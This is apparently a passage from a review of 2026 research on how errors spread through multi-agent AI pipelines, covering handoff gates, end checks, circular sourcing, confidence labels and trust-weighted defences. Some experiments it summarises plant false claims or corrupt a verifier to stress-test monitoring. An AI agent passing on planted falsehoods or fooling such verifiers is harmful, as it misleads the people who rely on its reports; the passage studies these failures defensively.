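For comparison, Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, study what agents can correct without looking anything up, when they exchange their reasoning before settling on an answer. Runtime monitoring means watching for errors while the agents are still working, instead of judging only the finished result.

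Two small, older models, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B, first answered multiple-choice questions separately. Each then read both models' reasoning and answered again. The table shows how many wrong answers each model corrected and how many correct answers it changed to wrong ones.

| Subject | Phi-3 accuracy | Fixed / spoiled | Gemma 2 accuracy | Fixed / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (58 questions) | 60.3% to 93.1% | 20 / 1 | 87.9% to 93.1% | 5 / 2 |
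| Machine learning (110) | 94.5% to 98.2% | 6 / 2 | 95.5% to 97.3% | 4 / 2 |
| Networking (98) | 83.7% to 91.8% | 11 / 3 | 90.8% to 89.8% | 5 / 6 |

Phi-3 fixed 37 answers and spoiled 6. Gemma 2, which started out more accurate, fixed 14 and spoiled 10. A third model, Llama 3.2, then read everything and gave a final answer. Compared with Gemma 2's original answers, it fixed 18 and spoiled 13. So the exchange mostly helped the weaker model. In cybersecurity, though, Phi-3 did more than copy Gemma 2, since it ended up above Gemma 2's original score.

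Sakib and Das also propose a warning signal for unreliable answers, which they define as

reasoning distance = 1 − similarity of the two explanations.

A large distance would suggest that the agents relied on different evidence or assumptions. However, the reported results cover the revised answers and do not show whether a large distance predicts an error. The distance would also miss cases in which both agents give the same wrong explanation.

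Reporting fixed and spoiled answers separately is also useful for fact-checking agents, because a single accuracy figure can fail to show that a checker removes many true claims along with the false ones.

### Missing and outdated sources

A checker often rejects a true claim because it finds no source for it. The evidence may be behind a paywall, in another language, or not online.

Suppose a checker examines 100 claims, of which 10 are false. It finds a suitable source for 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, and always judges correctly when it has a source. If it rejects every claim without a source, it stops all 10 false claims but also rejects 18 true ones. Its recall, the share of false claims that it flags, is 100%, but its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is 36%. If it lets claims without a source pass, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to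 80%, because two false claims get through.

Neither policy is right for every task. Keeping a third verdict for unsettled claims is usually better, because the next agent can then search again, leave the claim out or ask a person. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* uses separate labels for claims that the source contradicts, claims that it does not support and claims for which it gives conflicting evidence. The score in *Cited but Not Verified* combines contradicted and missing facts, which is reasonable for a strict test of citations but would be a poor rule for deleting claims.

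An outdated source is harder to notice because it gives a clear answer. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI has a language model write and maintain, is a recent example. The site stopped reviewing edits in April without telling anyone, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026). CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reports that activity resumed at the end of September. A checker that relied on the site that summer could have rejected true claims about recent events.

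A verifier agent can guard against outdated sources by comparing each source's date with the period the claim describes, and by preferring original records where they exist. A recent date on a page is weak evidence that the text is current, since a site can update the date without reviewing it.

### Sources read through another agent's notes

In larger research systems, the agent that writes the report may never see the original pages. A searcher finds and shortens them, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Each step can change a claim while leaving its citation in place.

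Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks and measured what share of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. The share was 58.7% in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. They then traced each failure back through the agents. If an agent's sentence did not follow from its inputs or lacked the right citations, they attributed the error to that agent. Otherwise they repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the information.

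In AI-Q, about 31% of these failures were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attributed to a real source that did not contain it.

AI-Q's researcher agent made mistakes in 71% of the sampled sentences, compared with 4% of the snippets copied from individual pages. Yet only 15% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the researcher, and 85% to the orchestrator. Evidently, many of the researcher's faulty notes never reached the report, or the orchestrator added its own errors to them.

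The notes are still a poor basis for fact-checking. In one case, a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator passed it on faithfully. A checker that compared the report with the notes would have found no discrepancy.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple remedies in AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one version, the orchestrator received the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. The share of sentences with a supporting citation rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their sentence rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. In the other version, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, which raised the two figures to 69.6% and 91.0%. The quality of the reports hardly changed. The standard errors were between 2 and 4 percentage points, so the gains are promising, but the estimates are not very precise.

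A simpler software check can catch some fabricated sources. Hirsch and colleagues logged every address the search tool returned and discarded citations to any other address. This removes invented links but doesn't show whether a real page supports the claim.

### Contaminated collections

So far the original documents have at least been separate from the agents' output. A collection becomes contaminated when unreliable or machine-written documents enter it and compete with better sources.

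In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated the spread of AI-written articles on the web, using 1,000 questions. They started with ten web pages for each question and added 20 AI-written articles, one at a time. These articles combined material from the original pages and were worded to rank well in searches. Once all 20 had been added, they made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results, whether a standard keyword method or a language model did the ranking. They also received between 82% and 87% of the citations in the final answers.

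The accuracy of the answers stayed between 68% and 71% throughout, and the AI-written articles were correct more often than the original pages, at 67% against 52%. A good machine-written summary can also be easier to use than its sources. But the articles in the collection are less independent of each other. A checker could find several that agree and treat them as separate confirmations, although all of them drew on the same few pages.

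Yu and colleagues also added articles in which a model had been used to replace facts with plausible errors. At the highest level of contamination, these articles took up 19% of the keyword method's top ten places, and accuracy fell from 68% to 66%. The language model kept nearly all of them out of the results. A better ranking method can therefore help against unreliable articles, but it did not protect against polished ones that displaced the originals.

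In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search systems (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The program may have misclassified some pages, and the figure does not show how many of the AI-generated pages contained errors.

Yu and colleagues suggest checking documents before they enter a search index. A filter could look for fluent text with few references, and a provenance graph could record which documents drew on which others. They also propose isolating agents that repeatedly publish unreliable material. The experiment did not test these proposals.

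### Circular grounding

The most misleading kind of contamination is circular grounding, in which a checker confirms a claim using a page written by another agent that had adopted the same error. For example, one agent invents a date, a second repeats it in an online article, and a third cites the article as proof. The third agent may have followed the checking procedure correctly, but its verdict adds no evidence that the date is right.

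It can even make the error spread further if a citation sways other agents the way the false claims of approval did in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

A little arithmetic shows why the origin of a page matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. A certain kind of source would repeat it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Finding the claim in one such source raises its probability of being true to

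0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%.

Three independent sources would raise the probability to 99.8%. If the second and third copied the first, it would stay at 89%. If an agent wrote the page after adopting the claim from the conversation under review, the page would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the probability would stay at 50%.

Some of the conditions for circular sourcing exist on the public web. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in which OpenAI's model used another company's AI-written encyclopedia as a source. Rahul M (2026) writes in *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* that the model did this selectively, on obscure or sensitive topics. On obscure topics, a checker would also have the fewest other pages to compare. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, nevertheless says AI is good at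 finding little-known details online, so ignoring such sites entirely would lose some useful leads. None of these reports traces a false claim from an AI system to a source and back again.

Circular sourcing can also happen within a single group of agents. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the notes of its own reporter agent instead of the source documents. In the AI Village, a checker that searched the shared files for the nonexistent mailing list would have found an empty file with the list's name. A sensible first rule is therefore to exclude the group's own messages, notes and files from the evidence for claims about the outside world.

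A whitelist goes further by accepting only named sources, such as company filings for sales figures. This keeps out most machine-written pages but leaves more true claims unconfirmed. Someone also has to maintain the list, because a trusted site may start publishing AI-written text or repeating claims from elsewhere.

A checker can search more widely if it tests whether its sources are independent. It traces each page back to its sources and counts all pages with the same origin as one. It can also look for copied wording, shared mistakes and pages that appeared only after the claim entered the agents' conversation. This takes more searches, and many pages don't name their sources. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes labelling web content with its origin, the documents it was derived from and the degree of human oversight. These labels would make tracing easier where publishers filled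 them in honestly, but an agent that believed an error could label its article correctly and still pass the error on.

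## Checking at every handoff compared with checking at the end

Developers can check only the finished report, or they can put a gate at each handoff that can stop or correct a message before the next agent reads it. A single check at the end is simpler, but by then other agents may have reworded a false claim, used it in calculations and drawn conclusions from it.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, compares the two approaches in detail. Gates at each handoff did far better than a check at the end, but the end check could not correct anything, so the comparison is less informative than it looks.

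### From a raw figure to an approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar built a four-agent pipeline that analyses company accounts. A Researcher extracts figures from official filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, and a Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words. A Reviewer then checks whether the report is consistent with itself. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

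The paper's example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spent producing what it sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher writes $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise over the previous year. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply-chain disruptions. The Reviewer finds no inconsistency and approves the report.

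By this point, more than one number is wrong. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a figure of about $65.7 billion the year before. The true figure would be about 4% lower than that, so the report is explaining a rise that did not happen.

Each rewrite also makes the error harder to check. If the report contains "$71.2 billion", a checker can compare that number with the filing. If the Writer keeps only the 8.3%, the checker has to find the figures for both years and redo the calculation. If only the phrase "cost headwinds" remains, there is hardly anything specific to look up.

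### Detection at each stage

To measure this loss, Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, which pairs questions about real filings with expert answers. After the Researcher finished, software altered two or three numbers in each text, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model.

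The researchers then looked for the errors in each agent's output. GPT-4o acted as a judge and had to identify suspicious claims by reasoning alone, without seeing the filings. Separately, a simple program compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

| Output | GPT-4o judge | Number-matching program | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
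| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The Reviewer mostly edited the text, so its step made little difference.

These percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, including any that had dropped out of the text. In a later run with a different model and no checks, 39% of the planted errors were missing from the final report, presumably because an agent had left those figures out. Some of the errors counted as undetected may therefore no longer have been in the text, so the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% probably overstates how much harder the remaining ones were to spot. However, conclusions based on a figure can remain in the report after the figure itself is left out.

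A better judge catches more errors, at least at the first stage. When checking the Researcher's output, Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. All four caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, since a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher or lower.

Singh and Pawar argue that no judge without access to the filings could catch every error. They are surely right about wrong figures that are plausible and consistent with the rest of the text. But Qwen missed only about half as many errors as the next best model, so the results don't show how close a stronger model could come to catching them all. The results also don't show how many correct figures the judges flagged.

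### An end check that could not correct the report

For the main comparison, the researchers switched all four agents to Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran three versions of the pipeline. The first had no checks. The second ran the number-matching program once, on the Reviewer's output. The third ran it at each of the three handoffs, marking wrong numbers and instructing the next agent to use the correct ones.

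| Result | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at each handoff clearly removed many errors. But the end check ran after the last agent had finished, and no agent received its findings, so it could not change the report. Its 58.4% is therefore a second measurement of the pipeline without checks, and the difference from the first, 60.7%, is presumably random variation between runs.

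Singh and Pawar conclude that when developers check matters more than whether they check. Their experiment can't establish this, because the gates differed from the end check in their power to correct errors as well as in timing. A fairer end check would send the wrong numbers and their correct values back to the Analyst and have the later agents redo their work. It would probably find many errors to send back, since the program still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's output in the earlier experiment. Gates should still have some advantage, because the end check would have to deal with the conclusions that rested on each wrong number and the agents would have to repeat work. These figures don't show how large that advantage is.

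*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) reports a similar contrast in five-stage research pipelines. Checks between stages reduced the spread of errors by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for detectors that judged only the final output. However, the checks between stages also used different methods, including comparisons with the retrieved evidence, so timing was not the only difference there either.

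### What the gates compared the numbers with

Singh and Pawar explain that each gate is a program that matches numbers and retrieves nothing, although they sometimes describe the gates as retrieval-based. When describing the first experiment, they list the program's reference values as FinanceBench's answers, the passages that support those answers, and the Researcher's text before the software altered it. The gates appear to use the same references, with a tolerance of 2% instead of 1%.

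The gates checked claims against a clean copy of the Researcher's text, which a real pipeline would not have. If the Researcher had misread a filing, a gate using that copy would accept the mistake. A gate that had to find its own evidence would also make search and reading errors, like any fact-checking agent. The results are better read as an estimate of what gates can achieve with very good references and for fairly large errors, since the tolerance would let an error of 1% through.

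### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar model the pipeline as a series of chances to escape. If s₁ is the share of errors that escape the first gate, s₂ the share that escape the second, and so on, then for a chain of n agents

share that survives = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁.

The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, so the formula gives

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

The measured share was 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap to number formats and rounding that the program failed to match. A more basic problem is that the formula assumes an error that escaped one gate is no more likely than any other to escape the next.

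If the three gates caught errors independently, together they would catch about 89% of them. They caught 76.9%, while the first gate alone caught 75.4%. The first gate caught 261 errors and the other two added only 5, about 6% of the 85 that the first gate missed. The formula assumes that the second gate alone would catch 52% of those 85. All three gates ran the same program, so it isn't surprising that they mostly missed the same errors.

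The escape rates also make the later gates look worse than they were. The last gate missed 89.3% of all planted errors, but most of those were no longer in the text when it ran. Dividing by the errors still present gives a rather different picture:

| Gate after | Errors still present | Flagged, out of all 346 | Flagged, out of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | about 78% |
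| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | about 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | about 43% |

So the second gate was nearly as good as the first at finding what was there. Only the last was clearly worse.

A simpler calculation comes closer to the measured result. The gates never flagged 23.1% of the errors. Without any checks, 60.7% of planted errors reached the final report. If unflagged errors survived at that rate, 0.231 × 0.607, or 14.0% of all planted errors, would reach the report. The other two percentage points in the measured result could be errors that the gates flagged but the agents kept.

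The Analyst seems to have kept many of the numbers that the first gate flagged. That gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% remained in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. The larger drop came after the second gate, when 24.6% of the errors remained in the Writer's output, compared with 65.9% without checks. The second gate may have helped mainly by repeating the warning. A single gate after the Researcher might therefore prevent far fewer errors than it flags, but Singh and Pawar did not test that version.

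### Corrections that the next agent did not use

The gates intervened on 266 errors. In 87 of these cases, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent did not carry the correct one forward, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality with gates (3.93, compared with 4.44 with the end check) to these gaps.

The gates may have lowered quality by less than that. The end check could not have improved the reports, so the 0.28 difference between its score of 4.44 and the 4.16 without checks suggests how much scores vary by chance. The gates scored only 0.23 below the unchecked pipeline, which is within that variation. The evaluator also scored internal consistency without knowing the true figures, so a fluent report built on a false number could outscore an accurate one with missing information.

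The paper also reports one false alarm among the 266 interventions. But 266 is also the number of planted errors the gates caught, so this count probably leaves out correct numbers that the gates flagged elsewhere in the text.

Other experiments suggest that a gate should supply the right answer and enough context to use it. In *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), models debated or reviewed answers to mathematics and science questions. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Most of the models were small or ran without extended reasoning, so current models may do better.

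*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested a message telling coding agents that verification had failed. The message raised the pass rate of all ten models, but the share of cases in which an agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3.2 to 8.9 percentage points. The agents doing the repairs had not seen the conversation in which the code was written and had to work out its purpose again.

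### Checks written along with the plan

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system that gives its checks more context. A planner agent divides a task into subtasks and writes tests for each one. Some tests are short Python programs that check, for example, whether an answer has the right format or satisfies an equation. Others are instructions for a language model that acts as the verifier.

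The agents exchange structured data with named fields instead of free text. A field named "cost_2025" can still contain a false number, but the name identifies what the number is meant to be for both the next agent and the verifier. If an output fails any test, the agent receives the reason and tries again, for up to three attempts by default. If the output still fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work restarts.

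Xu and colleagues compared VERIMAP with a version without checks and one in which a general verifier judged each output against its instructions. GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and GPT-4o-mini carried them out. The last column shows results for GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools.

| Test | No checks | General verifier | Planned tests | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several news articles (MultiHopRAG) | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
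| Short programs (HumanEval) | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Hard programming tasks (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

On every task, the system did better with planned tests than with no checks, though in Olympiad mathematics the whole system barely beat GPT-4.1 alone. On the hard programming tasks, the general verifier passed wrong results in 71.6% of cases. Only 28.4% of the final programs were correct, so it evidently passed every wrong one. The planned tests reduced wrong passes to 23.0% of cases, but they also rejected correct programs in 21.6% of cases.

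Much of the improvement came from replanning after a failed test. On the hard programming tasks, planned tests without replanning reached 31.1%, so replanning contributed 9.5 of the 12.2 points gained over no checks. In Olympiad mathematics, it contributed about half of the gain. The VERIMAP results therefore support letting checks send work back. They don't show whether checking at every handoff is better than checking at the end, because Xu and colleagues did not test an end check that could also send work back. The study also did not separate the effect of the structured data from that of the tests.

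### When a gate stops correct work

A check that can halt a pipeline can also cause harm. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested a commercial system that compares structured handoffs with fixed rules, such as the largest discount a contract allows. The checks use no language model. The 522 trials covered six simulated workflows of 6 to 15 agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. In one insurance case, the system stopped a payout of €1,310 when the correct amount was €810.

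But 35 of the 94 halts were false alarms, all caused by faults in the checking system. In 22 cases, the system had switched to its strictest setting because of events in earlier trials. It then required a source for each claim but checked only one place for it, so it missed sources that the agents had provided elsewhere. In another eight, it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as "no known allergies", as missing information.

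The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows, partly because the scoring in three of them counted any early halt as a prevented error. After Elina corrected the scoring to count false halts as failed work, the pipelines with gates did worse than those without them in four of the six workflows. Elina has since fixed the faults, but had tested the fixes only on saved outputs when the revised paper appeared.

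### Where to put a limited number of gates

Singh and Pawar recommend prioritising the first gate over any other. Their experiment was bound to favour it, because they planted every error just before that gate. The first gate checks the Researcher's text, so it can't catch a mistake that the Analyst makes afterwards.

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at every step of more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step damaged the final result most, followed by those in the first. Faults in the middle steps did the least damage because later agents could often correct them. Steps that combined output from several others were also more vulnerable. The researchers therefore check the last step first, then the first step, and then the middle steps with the most inputs. For the same number of checks, this order gave more accurate results than random or evenly spaced checks.

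Sherlock's check on the last step can replace a bad answer, which the end check in the financial pipeline could not. This probably explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. The workflows also ran mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the best order may differ for stronger models.

Real failures give more reason to check early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to trace 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error behind a failure typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Often the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

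Claude placed the start of the error within one step of a human label in 59% of the runs that had one. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude placed the error later than the label did, but they report no wider human check of its annotations. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often an early correction prevents a run from failing.

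## Confidence labels on claims

A developer who can run only a few checks can choose which claims to check, as well as where in the pipeline to check them. A confidence label helps with choosing claims by indicating how likely a claim is to be true, using a number or category attached to the claim, as in "Norvik's sales were $47 million (90%)". Ideally, a label lowers b, the chance of transmission, for doubtful claims and leaves it unchanged for sound ones. That works only if the label is roughly right and the next agent receives it and acts on it.

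### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence label is to ask the agent for one. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), the software shows an agent its final answer and asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be overconfident when it judges its own work.

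A second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, which *UMAS* (2026) writes in logarithms:

log P(answer) = the sum of log P(token) over all tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.

If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is their product, about 0.68. This number reflects how predictable the wording was, so a long true answer can score lower than a short false one.

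One way to set a confidence label is to ask a model the same question several times and count the answers that agree in meaning, even if their wording differs. If eight out of ten give the same sales figure, the label is 80%. But a model that has firmly learned something false will repeat it every time, and asking other models may not help, since they often make the same errors.

A separate scorer can also assign the confidence number. *Confidence scores for gated automation* trains a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), the receiving agent scores a message by solving the problem itself and comparing its reasoning with the message, ignoring any confidence the sender reported. This protects against an overconfident or dishonest sender, but the receiver has to redo the work and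 may make the same mistake.

### Calibration

Labels are calibrated if they match how often the claims turn out to be true. Suppose an agent labels 100 claims as 80% likely to be true, and 60 of them are true. The agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Labelling them all 60% would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help the next agent tell which 40 were false. It would be more useful to label 50 of the claims 90%, of which 45 are true, and the other 50 claims 30%, of which 15 are true. These labels are also calibrated, and they separate most of the true claims from most of the false ones.

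The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the label and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The three sets of labels score 0.28, 0.24 and 0.15.

Models differ a lot in calibration. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 averaged 90% confidence but was right 78% of the time, while Qwen3.8-Max was overconfident by only about 2 percentage points.

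### Voting, checking and abstaining

A receiving agent can use labels to weight a vote. One standard way is to turn each probability into odds and multiply the odds for each answer, which assumes that the voters err independently. Suppose one agent is 95% sure of answer A, or odds of 19 to 1. Two others are each 65% sure of answer B, or odds of 1.86 to 1 each and 3.4 to 1 together, so A wins. But if the first agent is right only 72% of the time when it reports 95%, its odds should be 2.6 to 1, and B should win. A weighted vote can therefore give the most influence to the most overconfident agent. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) uses stated confidence more sparingly, to choose an answer when the agents' votes do not decide one.

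A system can also use labels to decide which claims to check further. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, 2026) describes a fact-checker that retrieves evidence only when it is not confident enough to judge a claim without it. Instead of checking further, a system can abstain, which means withholding a doubtful answer.

In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained small agents, all based on Qwen3-8B, to produce and use confidence labels. After answering, an agent writes a short analysis of how reliable its answer is. The software then computes the label from the relative probabilities of two marker tokens. Training rewards correct answers and labels that match the outcome. The receiving agent trains on real reports from the first agent, with extra weight on the parts of its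 output that depend most on the label.

The researchers tried three arrangements. In a handoff, one agent answers part of a question from retrieved documents and a second agent continues from there. In fusion, two agents answer the same part and a third combines their reports. In review, a second agent keeps or revises the first one's answer. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

| Task | Trained without labels | Trained with labels | Labels then hidden | Labels then random |
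|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 47.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Fusion | 54.8% | 61.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Review, logic | 73.9% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| Review, mathematics | 72.9% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 73.1% |

Labels mattered most in the handoff and fusion tasks, where the receiving agent searched more often when the label showed low confidence. Hiding the label made little difference in mathematics, because a reviewer can judge a mathematical argument by reading it. Most of the gain in mathematics must therefore have come from the training. Random labels did more harm than hidden ones, especially in mathematics, because the reviewer had learned to trust the labels.

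Fan and colleagues also conclude that an uncalibrated label can mislead more than no label. They base this on a version that scored only 51.8% on fusion after they removed one part of the calibration training. However, they removed it only from the receiving agent, which still got calibrated labels from the others. The result with random labels is better evidence that bad labels do harm.

The gains from directed checking were small. Rechecking the least confident 20% of answers in the handoff task raised accuracy by 0.74 points, while rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17. Abstaining had a much larger effect. When the system gave only its most confident 20% of answers, 86% to 97% of them were correct, depending on the task, but the other 80% of questions went unanswered.

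### A statistical limit on accepted errors

A system that abstains needs a threshold, and a developer may want some assurance about how many errors will get past it. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) sets the threshold to limit the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

Several agents assess each claim, and the system lowers its confidence when they disagree about the facts. A procedure called Learn-Then-Test then tries different thresholds on a calibration set of claims whose truth is already known. For each threshold, it tests whether the data are strong enough to rule out a false discovery rate above the limit. The system can then use the most permissive threshold that passes. The calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance, so such guarantees usually hold with a stated probability.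 *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), for example, uses 90%.

At a limit of 2%, Kostka and Chudziak's method reached a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler scores. Recall here presumably means the share of true claims that the system accepts. If 900 of 1,000 claims were true, the system would accept about 645 of them and at most 13 false ones, and withhold about 340 claims. With the simpler scores, it would withhold about 565. Even with the better method, meeting the limit means that someone has to check the withheld claims or do without them.

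The guarantee also assumes that new claims resemble those in the calibration set. *GridAnchor* (2026), which applies related statistics to agents that manage power grids, warns that this assumption can fail when the season or an agent changes. Some of these methods also assume that claims are independent of each other, which is doubtful when one agent bases its claim on another's.

Disagreement among agents can't reveal an error that they all share. The threshold accounts for such errors only to the extent that they occurred in the calibration set. If they were common among the highest-scoring claims in that set, every useful threshold might fail, and the system could then not accept any claims.

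### Trust weights for whole agents

Jamshidi's defence labels whole agents by how many false claims they make. The main experiments used six agents, two running each of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Over five rounds, the agents read their neighbours' answers and answered again.

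After each round, a separate verifier splits every answer into atomic claims and marks the false ones. If H is the share of an agent's claims that are false, its trust weight is

w = 1 / (1 + λH),

where λ sets how quickly trust falls. With λ = 5, for example, an agent with 20% false claims has a weight of 0.5. The software isolates an agent by switching it off if H goes above 0.2, and it uses the weights in a final vote. The weights thus come from the verifier. An agent's own confidence has a less helpful role, because the software is more likely to pass on a message if its sender is confident.

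The defence lowered the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. The amplification factor, the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first, fell from 1.34 to 1.08. The effective reproduction number, an estimate of how many agents adopt a false claim from each agent that holds it, fell from 1.08 to 0.81. A number below 1 implies that individual errors die out, but the hallucination rate still rose by 8% from the first round to the last, perhaps because agents kept producing new errors.

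These figures come from runs under attack, in which Jamshidi planted false claims or corrupted the verifier. Without an attack, undefended groups had an amplification factor of 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another, so there was little or no growth to prevent. The results are therefore better evidence about planted errors than about ordinary hallucinations.

Jamshidi also tested parts of the defence separately:

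| Defence | Hallucination rate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 1.34 |
| Trust weights | 9.7% | 1.23 |
| Verification | 8.9% | 1.18 |
| Isolation | 10.4% | 1.26 |
| Trust weights and verification | 8.3% | 1.14 |
| All three | 7.2% | 1.08 |

This isolates the effect of the weights on amplification, though not on the reproduction number. The weights reduced amplification by 0.11 on their own but by only 0.04 when verification was already in place. Even the version with weights alone needs the verifier's findings to calculate them. The published algorithm uses the weights only in the vote after the last round, so it is unclear how they reduced amplification. The paper describes them as also limiting an agent's influence during the rounds, but gives no formula for this.

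The defence depends heavily on its verifier's accuracy. When Jamshidi randomly altered 30% of the verdicts, amplification rose to 1.33, about the same as with no defence. With accurate verdicts, the defence also helped groups of 3 to 12 agents, although the reproduction number rose from 0.68 in the smallest group to 0.96 in the largest. Some of the paper's tables contain conflicting figures, including for the hallucination rate without an attack, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

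### Whether agents heed labels

Fan and colleagues trained their agents to use labels. Most agents have no such training, and a label may not affect a model's decision even when the model interprets it correctly.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this with 500 scenarios and 13 models. In one test, two sources disagreed and one had a better record of accuracy. The researchers swapped the records and measured how much the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better record.

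| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source almost every time, but some hardly used that information. The same gap would probably appear with probabilities on single claims, although these are a different kind of label from a source's record. Instructions can narrow this gap. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, adding a rule for weighing the evidence increased the effect of the records by 39 and 47 points, compared with a structured list of the evidence without the rule.

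Agents that heed labels also risk believing false ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a statement, even when nothing authenticates the source.

### Labels lost in summaries

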